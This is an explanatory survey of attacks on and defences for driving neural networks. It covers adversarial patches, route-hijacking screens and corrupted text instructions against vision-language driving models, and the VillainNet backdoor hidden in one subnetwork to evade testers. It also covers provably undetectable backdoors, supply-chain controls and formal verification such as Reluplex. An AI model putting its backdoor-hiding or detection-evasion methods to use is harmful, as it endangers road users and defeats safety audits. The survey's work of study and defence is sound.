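A wrong output does not always make the car move wrongly. *UniAda* (2026) reports an average steering error of 3.54 degrees on recorded real-world video, where the error could not change the next image. Whether a car would have left its lane depends on how long the error lasts and what the control code does with it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that hid objects from a detector more than 70 percent of the time could still fail to affect a complete driving system.

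Closed-loop tests avoid this problem because the model's output moves a real or simulated car and so determines what the camera records next. *AD²* (2026) says that such tests of end-to-end systems under attack have been very limited. Three recent studies used closed-loop tests. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed printed patterns in the scene. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, used a screen on the back of a vehicle in front. Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, corrupted the text the model received and left the images unchanged.

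| Study | Driving system | Attacker's knowledge | Baseline | Result | Did the path change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA simulator | Model weights, but not the surrounding code | Same routes without a patch, all completed | Stopping attack worked on all three; steering attack failed on TCP and NEAT | Yes for stopping, no for steering |
| Sun and colleagues | SimLingo, a VLA, and TCP, in CARLA | Model weights, or no access to the model | The victim's intended route | 34 of 39 routes hijacked (87%) | Yes, to a destination the attacker chose |
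| Teymoorianfard and colleagues | NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, both VLAs, in the AlpaSim simulator | Inputs and outputs only | Same scenes with the original text | Path deviated in up to 72% of runs | Yes |

The steering attacks by Wong and colleagues failed even though the patches misled the models. On a straight road, a patch made TCP's model aim left, towards the opposing lane, but the car kept going straight. TCP's model outputs points for the car to pass through, and conventional code turns them into steering. If the points are too far from the next position on the GPS route, a rule discards them and uses the GPS position instead. When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the car left its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without its rules, probably because of how its control code works.

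According to the researchers, the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 percent of locations in the simulated town. But nothing in the agents overrode an unnecessary stop, which is also dangerous if another car is close behind. The case study covered only two locations, and the stopping patch worked on TCP only after the researchers corrected its colours for the simulator's lighting.

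Sun and colleagues nevertheless report high success rates against TCP. The vehicle in front carried a screen and a backward-facing camera, and if the victim did not turn sharply enough, the screen changed to a pattern with a stronger effect. The researchers had optimised the patterns against the most unfavourable backgrounds and navigation signals they could generate. This may explain why their attack succeeded where the fixed patch failed, but the two groups used different routes and attacks, so their results are not directly comparable. A real attacker would have to stay in front of the victim for the whole journey. The only physical test was on a DonkeyCar, a small model car.

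The text attack was much simpler. At each step of the drive, Teymoorianfard and colleagues randomly changed capital letters, scrambled words or added wrong characters in the instruction. They kept its meaning recognisable and did not search for the most harmful version. They counted an attack as successful only if the car strayed further than it did with clean text by more than a set threshold, for a sustained period. Collisions and driving off the road or in the wrong lane also became more common.

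The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they output a path, but changes in the reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the path. Sometimes the path changed a lot while the explanation stayed nearly the same, so a supervisor who relied on the explanation could miss the attack. Simple rules for cleaning up the text instructions greatly reduced the problem. Text is easier to clean up than images because a misspelled instruction usually has an obvious correct form, unlike an image of a dirty road.

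Vulnerability also differs between models. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested planners on recorded drives. For the DiffusionDrive planner, a patch raised the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9 to 22.8 percent. Another planner's score dropped by no more than 3.3 percent, but that planner was still highly vulnerable to digital changes to the image, so its resistance to a patch is not evidence of general robustness.

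### Drivers, other sensors and other cars

Tesla's argument that the driver can take over is reasonable for a slow turn at an intersection. It is weaker on a motorway, because the openpilot patch took the car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds and drivers take 2.5 seconds on average to react. However, a car that leaves its lane does not necessarily crash immediately, and a driver who already has both hands on the wheel may react faster than average.

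Drivers may also see no reason to take over before the attack succeeds. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people the road as it would look 2.5 seconds before that point. For the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15 percent decided to take over, no more than for a clean repair patch.

The Camry's other safety functions helped little. Its automatic emergency braking did not activate in any of the ten collisions, and the collision warning sounded in five, on average only 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane departure warning did not trigger because it relied on the same false lane positions as the steering.

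A second source of information helps only if the attack does not affect it too, as the GPS rules in TCP show. The 2019 Model S had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but according to Tencent Keen Security Lab, its steering in the intersection relied only on the lane lines from the camera. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that Tesla has since left out radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A detailed map could expose a false lane, but Sato and colleagues warn that errors in the car's estimated position would cause false alarms.

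Tests on cars from several manufacturers provide the best evidence that these attacks are less dangerous than they look. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tried published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems without access to their models. Of 30 combinations of attack and system, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. So an attack developed on one model often fails on another, although *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports some transfer between SimLingo and an older driving model, TransFuser.

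An attacker who develops the attack on a car of the target model does not need this kind of transfer. The attack only has to work on other cars with the same weights and keep working after the next update. The closest evidence on updates is again from openpilot, where patches made for one version of the lane model worked on other versions 63 percent of the time on average. The three versions differed greatly in design, so a patch might keep working after a routine retraining more often than that, but none of these studies measured this. A manufacturer could test it before each release and use the result in the feasibility score of its ISO/SAE 21434 risk assessment.

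### Routes that would make the attack remote

These attacks are not remote, because someone has to put a sticker on the road or drive in front of the victim. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* reports a related objection from experts, who considered the sticker attack outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. The objection is fair if the concern is a stranger attacking thousands of cars over the internet. But the weakness in the model remains, and an attacker could exploit it through any network connection that carries the model's inputs.

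The most direct digital route is to break into the driving computer. The Tencent team did this in its experiments and replaced camera images in the computer's memory with its own. An attacker with that much control could forge the steering angle instead, as the team also did. Altering the image would mainly help to hide the attack, because the wrong steering request would come from the model itself.

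Messages from other vehicles and roadside equipment are another route for attacks. *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, by Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues, lists data that driver-assistance systems receive this way and use for planning and control, including commands from a remote control centre. If a trained model uses such data, an attacker who controls a legitimate sender could mislead it with false values in messages that still have valid signatures.

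Attacks through text instructions are newer and may prove the easiest. Teymoorianfard and colleagues point out that a driving model may receive its instructions through speech recognition, a voice assistant or other software that processes text. If any of that software runs on a server, an intruder there could alter the instructions without touching the car. In their study, the researchers changed the model's text input directly and did not break into a server, so how hard a break-in would be is unknown.

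None of these studies documents a malicious attack of this kind in ordinary traffic. Their results come from simulators, recorded drives, scale models and the researchers' own tests. The only statement from a manufacturer is Tesla's 2019 claim that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by anything in the Tencent report. Tesla had an interest in saying so and could have missed a case, since such attacks are hard to recognise in a car's logs.

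## VillainNet: a backdoor hidden in a driving network

An attacker who uses stickers or a printed patch has to find a mistake that the model already makes. A backdoor lets the attacker choose the mistake, but planting it requires access to the model's training or weights. Every copy of the model then carries the backdoor, so a tester who examines any copy has some chance of finding it. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology reduced that chance by hiding a backdoor in a part of the model that a car would use only in certain conditions. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in October 2025, describes the method.

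### One set of weights, many networks

A car that processes thirty images a second has about 33 milliseconds for each. Large models are usually more accurate but slower. A super network lets a computer switch between large and small models while it is running, without storing each one separately. It is a single model from which the computer selects a smaller network, or subnetwork, by using only some of its layers and part of each layer. Once the super network is trained, developers can extract subnetworks without further training, as *SuperServe* (2023) explains.

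Oygenblik and colleagues give the example of a car in a storm. It drives slowly, so it has more time to process each image, and it needs a more accurate model because visibility is poor. It therefore selects a large subnetwork. On a clear day it drives faster and selects a small one.

In the notation used for other models, the output is y = f(x, θₛ), where s is the selected subnetwork and θₛ is the part of the weights θ that subnetwork uses. Activation of an ordinary backdoor depends only on whether the image x contains the trigger, but activation of a VillainNet backdoor also depends on s, so a tester who shows the trigger to the wrong subnetwork sees nothing unusual.

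The backdoor is hard to confine because the subnetworks share weights. When the researchers poisoned a super network in the usual way, the backdoor worked in nearly all its subnetworks. They then trained only one subnetwork on the poisoned images, but the backdoor still worked more than half the time in every subnetwork that needed over 150 million operations per image (the largest needed 445 million).

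VillainNet trains the target subnetwork to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, and trains other randomly chosen subnetworks to give the correct answer to the same images. This corrective training is stronger for subnetworks less similar to the target. VillainNet measures similarity by the amount of computation, the arrangement of layers or the number of shared weights.

The attacker may not want to confine the backdoor to one subnetwork, because the car might never select that subnetwork. When computation is the measure, the backdoor spreads to some subnetworks that need a similar amount of computation, which the car might use in similar driving conditions.

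### The press figures and the paper

The attacker in the study knows the super network's architecture and the rules the car uses to select subnetworks. The main ways to plant the backdoor are publishing a poisoned model that others reuse, working for the developer, and infecting the training servers with malware. Developers often share super networks because training one can take more than a thousand hours of computing on graphics processors.

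The researchers tested two super networks, based on the image-recognition designs MobileNetV3 and ResNet. The task was to label single images from one of two datasets, photographs of German traffic signs or CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten everyday categories. They added a coloured square as the trigger to 10 percent of the training images and gave those images the attacker's chosen label.

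Georgia Tech described the work in a January 2026 article, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*. The article's three main figures all come from the paper, but the paper's account is more limited.

| Press account | Paper |
|---|---|
| 99% success when activated | 75.0% to 99.9%, depending on the model, dataset and target |
| Up to 10 quintillion configurations | Up to 10¹⁹, the same number, for the general design; the tested networks had fewer options |
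| 66 times the computation to detect | An average for one model and dataset, with a range from 14.9 to 250 |

The backdoor worked least often on traffic signs with MobileNetV3, at 75.0 percent of the time in the smallest subnetwork and 80.7 percent in the largest. In the four sizes in between, it worked 91.2 to 99.3 percent of the time. Without poisoning, the model gave the attacker's label to about 3 percent of images with the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary traffic signs stayed at about 94 to 96 percent, so a normal accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

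In two of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and target that the researchers tried, the backdoor also worked well in a subnetwork that was not the target. Both combinations used ResNet on CIFAR-10, and the success rates in the non-target subnetworks were 99.4 and 72.3 percent. The researchers checked the smallest, medium and largest subnetworks for each combination.

The figure of 10 quintillion applies when every block of layers can have its own width. The tested networks had five stages, with one width shared by all the blocks in a stage, and the listed configurations use three widths and three depths. If nothing else varies, there are (3 × 3)⁵, or 59,049, combinations, which is far fewer but still more than a tester would want to examine.

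The factor of 66 comes from a sampling test. For each of 12 attacks, the researchers drew 1,000 subnetworks at random and counted those in which the trigger worked noticeably more often than in a clean model. If a share p of the subnetworks shows the attack, a tester has to draw 1/p subnetworks on average to find one. The attack that was hardest to find showed in 4 of the 1,000 subnetworks, which means 250 draws on average, and the easiest showed in 67, which means 14.9. The average across the 12 attacks is 66 draws.

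A tester needs about 196 draws to have a 95 percent chance of finding an attack that appears in one subnetwork out of 66. The average number of draws is too few for a safety check, because an unlucky tester would need more.

The researchers knew the trigger and did not run a backdoor detector. In one attack on the largest subnetwork, 66 of the 1,000 sampled subnetworks counted as showing the attack, but the trigger worked no more than 8.53 percent of the time in any of them. A tester searching for an unknown trigger could easily miss such a weak effect, so detection may take more than 66 times the effort.

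A carmaker controls the selection rules, so instead of sampling at random it could limit the car to, say, twelve subnetworks and test all twelve. The attack works only if the car uses the poisoned subnetwork, so that subnetwork would have to be among the twelve. Oygenblik and colleagues use the word "infeasible" for an exhaustive search of all possible subnetworks, although the press account applies it to detection itself. Testing twelve would take about twelve times as much work as testing one, and the detector could still miss the backdoor.

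Oygenblik (2025) reports in *VillainNet Presented at CCS25* that the conference's artifact committee awarded the work its badge for reproducible results, which gives the measurements some independent support.

### No vehicle and no hijacked taxi

The press account describes a hypothetical attack in which rain activates a backdoor in a self-driving taxi, and the attackers then hold the passengers hostage and threaten to crash. The experiments support only part of this scenario. The researchers did not test a vehicle, a driving simulator or a production system.

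Rain could make a car select the poisoned subnetwork, but in the experiments the image also had to contain the trigger. The subnetwork then labeled the image incorrectly, for example as a different traffic sign. A wrong speed limit could be dangerous if the car's control code acted on it, but it would not let an attacker steer the car or communicate with its passengers. That would require a backdoor in a model that controls steering or a separate way into the car's computers.

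The press account also claims that the weakness can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI. The method requires a super network, and neither the paper nor the press account names a production car that uses one. A carmaker could be using one without disclosing it. *AutoTailor* (2025) describes obstacles to developing and deploying super networks on small devices, which suggests that the technique was not yet routine in late 2025.

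### A definition of undetectable

VillainNet makes a backdoor harder to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already proved a stronger result for certain models in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing it very slightly.

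Their definition of "undetectable" compares two models, one trained honestly and one containing a backdoor. An auditor receives one of them at random and has to say which it is. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing, where "efficient" means its running time does not grow explosively with the size of the model.

The result depends on whether the auditor has black-box or white-box access. White-box access here includes the training data as well as the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that white-box undetectability is the stronger property, because a white-box auditor can run every black-box test and also inspect the model.

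Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box backdoor works for any model. It adds a small program that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest and, if so, overrides the model's answer. Finding such an input without the secret key is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Almost all of modern cryptography depends on this unproven assumption. However, an auditor who can inspect the weights may find the signature check, because it is part of the model.

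The white-box backdoor hides in random numbers. One version uses a simple network that adds up many cosines and answers yes or no according to the sign of the sum:

h(x) = sign Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Training sets the weights wᵢ, while the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. In simplified form, the attacker chooses the gᵢ so that adding a secret pattern to the input x shifts every cosine by about half a period. Each cosine then changes sign, and so does the answer. Without the secret, distinguishing the gᵢ from ordinary random numbers would require solving lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a grid with very many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to design encryption that should resist quantum computers.

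This proves only that some backdoors are undetectable, and there is no such proof for VillainNet. The white-box proof covers networks with a single layer of random weights, a limitation that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) emphasises. Modern driving models have many layers, and training normally changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues also expected many backdoors planted through poisoned data to be detectable, because existing statistical methods can find traces of them.

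The cosine backdoor also gives its owner less power than it seems to. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs even stronger than those the key provides.

### Proofs for deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the theory to deep networks. Their backdoor makes two clearly different inputs produce almost the same output. A driving model, for example, could treat an altered image of a blocked road like the original image of an empty one. Their proof requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, and it limits how much the remaining layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. Under these conditions, even an auditor with unlimited computing power can hardly distinguish the backdoored model from one without a backdoor.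 Using the backdoor without the secret is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, studied models closer to those that companies use. They planted backdoors in a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, two common types of image model, by changing one layer after training. A model that distinguishes two classes must contain an internal direction leading from one to the other, and the backdoor strengthens that direction. Five existing defences failed to neutralise the backdoor without making the model unusable. But the researchers only conjecture that it is undetectable, and they assume that the customer has no clean copy of the model to compare it with.

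Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if information about the trigger enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, an attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. The training process must be able to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can learn it by running the same process.

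This result has limited use for a carmaker. After a suspicious crash, the carmaker might have only one image with the trigger, while the attacker may have used thousands. The proof also assumes that the defender knows the training procedure, which for VillainNet would probably include the choice of target subnetwork. Kaneko tested the theory on language models rather than driving models, and the theory covers how to reconstruct the trigger rule, not how to detect or remove the backdoor.

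### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Practical defences usually look for typical signs of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, one of the five that Eggen and colleagues tried, searches for the smallest change that makes a model assign any image to a given class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may contain a trigger for it. Fine-pruning instead removes weights that are inactive on normal images and then retrains the model a little. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* notes that pruning methods often fail to identify the weights responsible for the backdoor. According to *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), conditional backdoors are even harder to detect because the model behaves much like a clean one until the condition is met.

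Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but the usual training method no longer changes it. They also analysed a defence that adds random noise to the input and averages the answers. The defence works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise is added can make a larger change.

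Two of the same researchers later worked on a defence that does not depend on detection. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare it to hand-washing, which removes germs whether or not anyone has seen them. The defence replaces a question that the attacker may have corrupted with several random questions whose answers together give the answer to the original.

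Suppose a program adds whole numbers modulo n, the way a clock adds hours, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels u. Each of the three steps has a 15 percent chance of being wrong, so all three are right at least 55 percent of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

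For trained models, the method has a proof only if the correct answers are close to a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a short series of yes-or-no decisions. A rule that makes the steering correction proportional to the car's distance from the middle of the lane is linear, but it doesn't require a trained model. No such pattern is known for finding the lane in an image. A computer cannot add a random picture to a road scene and then recover the lane position by subtracting the lane positions of two simpler scenes.

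### Records, signatures and access to training

Since neither detection nor removal is reliable, a carmaker also has to protect the process that produces the model. It can record where the training data and any purchased weights came from, sign the files, and restrict who can change the data, the training code and the finished model. UN Regulation No. 155 already requires carmakers to manage supplier risks. The table applies these controls to the three attack routes that Oygenblik and colleagues describe, and to an attack that replaces the weights after signing.

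| Attack | Record of origin | Signature | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model from outside | Identifies the source and the cars affected | Valid if the supplier signed the poisoned model | Does not protect the supplier's training |
| Malicious insider | Can show who made a change, if the insider cannot edit the record | Valid if the change came before signing | Helps if changes need a second person's approval |
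| Malware on training servers | Helps to repeat the training on a clean computer | Valid if the malware acted before signing | Makes infection harder |
| Replacement after signing | Provides the original for comparison | Invalid, so the car can reject the file | Protects the signing key |

To sign a model, the manufacturer calculates a short digest of the file that contains θ and signs the digest with a secret key. The car recalculates the digest and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the file since it was signed, the digest will differ and the check will fail. A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of the key signed these exact weights. But the check never calculates f(x, θ) for any image x, so it can't detect a backdoor that was already in the weights when they were signed.

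A model file that behaves well when the manufacturer signs it may become harmful later. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Until Sparse*, built a backdoor that stays inactive in the released model until sparsification, a routine step that sets some weights to zero to make the model run faster. A carmaker that tested the supplier's original file and then sparsified it would install a different model from the one it had tested. The carmaker therefore has to test and sign the final version, and record every step that produced it.

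A customer could go further and require proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. Cryptographic methods can provide this, but they require considerably more computation than the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that such a proof would not be enough, because their white-box backdoor uses the correct program and data and changes only the random numbers used in training. The customer would have to supply those numbers or have several independent servers generate them together. This approach suits a supplier that only provides computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the customer also depends on the supplier's expertise to design the training.

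Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using their own backdoor to prove who trained a model. The trainer shows that they know the secret pattern, which nobody else can feasibly find. This could settle a dispute about a model's origin, but the same secret lets the trainer manipulate the model.

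## Testing and proving software: ISO 26262 and the ACAS Xu networks

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed a model since the manufacturer signed it, but not that the car will steer properly with it. To make conventional software behave properly, carmakers follow Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software development. Its methods are meant to find mistakes rather than attacks, but they also matter for security because an attacker can exploit a mistake that testing missed.

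### Requirements, reviews and coverage

Work under ISO 26262 begins with a hazard, such as wheels that lock under braking. The manufacturer sets a safety goal that would prevent the hazard and refines it step by step into requirements for hardware and software. Each requirement inherits an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from its goal, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the underlying principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the risk from software failures to an acceptable level. The standard therefore recommends more and stricter methods as the ASIL rises, rather than focusing on measuring an error rate.

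The invented anti-lock brake controller, for example, has to reduce the pressure at any wheel with more than 20 percent slip when the car is moving faster than 10 km/h. The programmer writes a line that releases the pressure if the speed is above 10 and the slip is above 0.2. A reviewer can compare that line with the requirement and trace the requirement back to the hazard. A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, might warn that the slip formula divides by the car's speed, which is zero when the car is stopped.

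Testers then run the code with inputs derived from the requirements and measure coverage to find code the tests have not reached. ISO 26262 has three coverage measures for individual software units.

| Measure | What the tests have to run | Enough for the brake rule | Highly recommended at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Every line | 50 km/h with 25% slip | ASIL A and B |
| Branch coverage | Both outcomes of every decision | The same test, plus 5 km/h with 15% slip | ASIL B, C and D |
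| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Each condition changing the outcome on its own | 50 km/h with 25% slip, 5 km/h with 25%, and 50 km/h with 15% | ASIL D |

Suppose the programmer mistakenly wrote "or" instead of "and". The code would still pass the tests for statement and branch coverage, because it releases the brake pressure when both conditions hold and does nothing when neither does. It would fail the MC/DC test at 5 km/h with 25 percent slip, because it releases the pressure when it should not.

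The design recommendations become stricter in the same way. For example, the standard makes no recommendation about running independent redundant software in parallel at ASIL A or B, but recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D.

### Full coverage of a faulty network

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum z, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is "on" when z is positive, so it outputs z, and "off" when z is negative, so it outputs 0.

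Two such units are enough to build a very simple steering controller:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Here x is the car's distance in metres to the left of the lane's centre, from 0 to 2, and y is the correction to the right. The correction grows with the distance up to one metre and then stays at 1. If faulty training gives the second unit a weight of −3 instead of −1, the network outputs 2 − 3 = −1 at x = 2, which steers the car further left and out of its lane.

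A tester tries x = 0.5. The first unit is on and the second is off, so this one test runs every line of the program and exercises both outcomes of its only decision, whether z is positive. That decision has a single condition, so the test also achieves full MC/DC, the measure for ASIL D. Both networks output the correct value, 0.5. The fault is in a weight, which the program reads as data, so coverage of the program cannot reveal it.

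Counting the units that tests switch on, instead of the lines they run, can still miss the fault. A further test at x = 1.2 switches on the second unit, but the faulty network outputs 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, which still steers towards the middle of the lane. The output changes sign only at x = 1.5, a value that does not appear in any requirement.

*Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) singles out inspection and structural coverage, among other Part 6 practices, as needing special treatment for neural networks. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki reviewed the 34 techniques for software units in the standard's first edition. About 40 percent, such as a rule against using one variable name for several purposes, did not apply to machine learning at all. Others worked unchanged. For instance, engineers can inject faults into a network by altering some of its weights to see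 how the rest of the system responds.

They also count boundary-value tests as directly applicable, because these need only inputs and outputs. But the boundary that matters in the faulty controller is at 1.5 metres, and a tester working from the requirements has no reason to test there.

Where a complete specification is impossible, Salay and colleagues suggested a partial one, for example that a pedestrian is less than nine feet (2.7 metres) tall. They also advised against encouraging end-to-end models under ISO 26262, because any division of work inside such a model emerges from training and can change arbitrarily when the model is retrained. Carmakers have since moved toward end-to-end models.

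### An aircraft controller with five inputs

A partial specification is most useful if someone can prove that a model meets it for every relevant input. The standard test case for such proofs is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises whether and in which direction to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified aircraft computers. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

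Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two other values, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice, determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network scores five options: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary, and a weak turn (1.5 degrees a second) or strong turn (3 degrees a second) to either side. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

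ACAS Xu suits formal proof unusually well. Its five inputs all have a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left" as limits on their values, and the original table shows what the answer should be. Earlier certification work had tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that no number of simulations can exclude an error between the tested inputs.

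### Proving a bound by splitting

A proof for the two-unit controller, for example, must establish that y is at least 0 for every x from 0 to 2, which means that the car never steers away from the middle of the lane.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, calculates the lowest and highest value of each part separately. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. For y to reach −1, x would have to be 0 in the first unit and 2 in the second, but interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same x.

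Splitting the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, solves the problem:

- For x from 0 to 1, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- For x from 1 to 2, both units are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The true range of y is therefore 0 to 1, and checking two cases proves the property for infinitely many inputs. If the weight is −3, the upper case gives y = 3 − 2x, which is negative when x is above 1.5, so the same method finds the fault.

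Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network have up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

Reluplex avoids checking most of the cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, and searches for an input that violates the property. It treats each unit's sum z and its output as separate variables, and at first allows an output that z would not produce. It then repairs these mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into one case with a unit on and another with it off only after repairing that unit repeatedly, five times in the experiments.

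After each split, the algorithm recalculates the limits on the other variables, which often shows that further units can only be on or only be off. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others. If the search finds consistent values, they are a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

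There is a limit to how far such shortcuts can go. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. They did it by turning a famous logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions of the form "at least one of these three holds". If true is 1 and false is 0, one ReLU can represent each condition:

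1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

The result is 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 otherwise. Any method that quickly verified every network would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, and nobody has found a way to do that. A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network once. The theorem concerns the worst case, so particular networks can still be feasible to verify.

### What held for the aircraft and what did not

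Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on most of the 45.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower aircraft: "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unresolved |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| Aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | All proved |
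| Aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unresolved |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | All proved |

The 35 refutations were harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the developers accepted this, so the property was wrong rather than the networks. The refutation near the bottom of the table was a real discrepancy from the original table, and it had also appeared in simulations. The developers planned to remove it by retraining the network, and would then have to repeat any proofs about that network.

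The proofs were slow, with one property of one network taking 50 hours. On eight easier problems with a limit of four hours each, the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight within 93 seconds each. Reluplex used ordinary rounded computer arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

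Unlike any amount of testing, a proof of this kind covers every input within the stated limits, including any that an attacker might choose and any that triggers a backdoor. If someone had trained an ACAS Xu network to report "clear of conflict" for one exact combination of distance, heading and speed with the other aircraft directly ahead, a proof attempt using a sound method would fail, even if the tester did not suspect a backdoor.

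### Verification in 2026

Researchers now compare neural network verification tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams for 2025, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools for 2026. A query consists of one network, one property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

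| Networks | Property | Time limit per query | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 units each | Ten properties over ranges of inputs | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 (139 proved, 47 refuted) |
| Traffic-sign recognition, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Slight pixel changes leave the answer the same | Up to 480 seconds | 36 of 45 (all refuted) |
| CIFAR-100 pictures, 19 to 21 layers | Same | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
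| TinyImageNet pictures, 19 layers | Same | 100 seconds | 178 of 200 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu query, so problems that took hours or days in 2017 now take less than two minutes with better hardware and methods. The strongest tools combine splitting with linear bounds, which preserve the connection that interval arithmetic loses. For x between 0 and 2, the first unit in the two-unit controller outputs x and the second outputs at most x/2. So y is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative in this range, and this proves the property without splitting.

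The traffic-sign result is the least encouraging for carmakers. No tool proved any property of these networks, and the best tool found altered images that changed the network's answer in 36 of 45 queries. The queries cover only nine images, each tested with changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness steps per pixel value. The networks are also an unusual type, with most weights reduced to +1 or −1 to save computing power, so other sign-recognition models may do better.

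The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how much its input may change as well as on its size. The best tool proved all 18 queries on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those queries allowed changes to only one pixel. When the permitted change is small enough, most units stay either on or off for every allowed input, so the tool has few units to split into separate cases.

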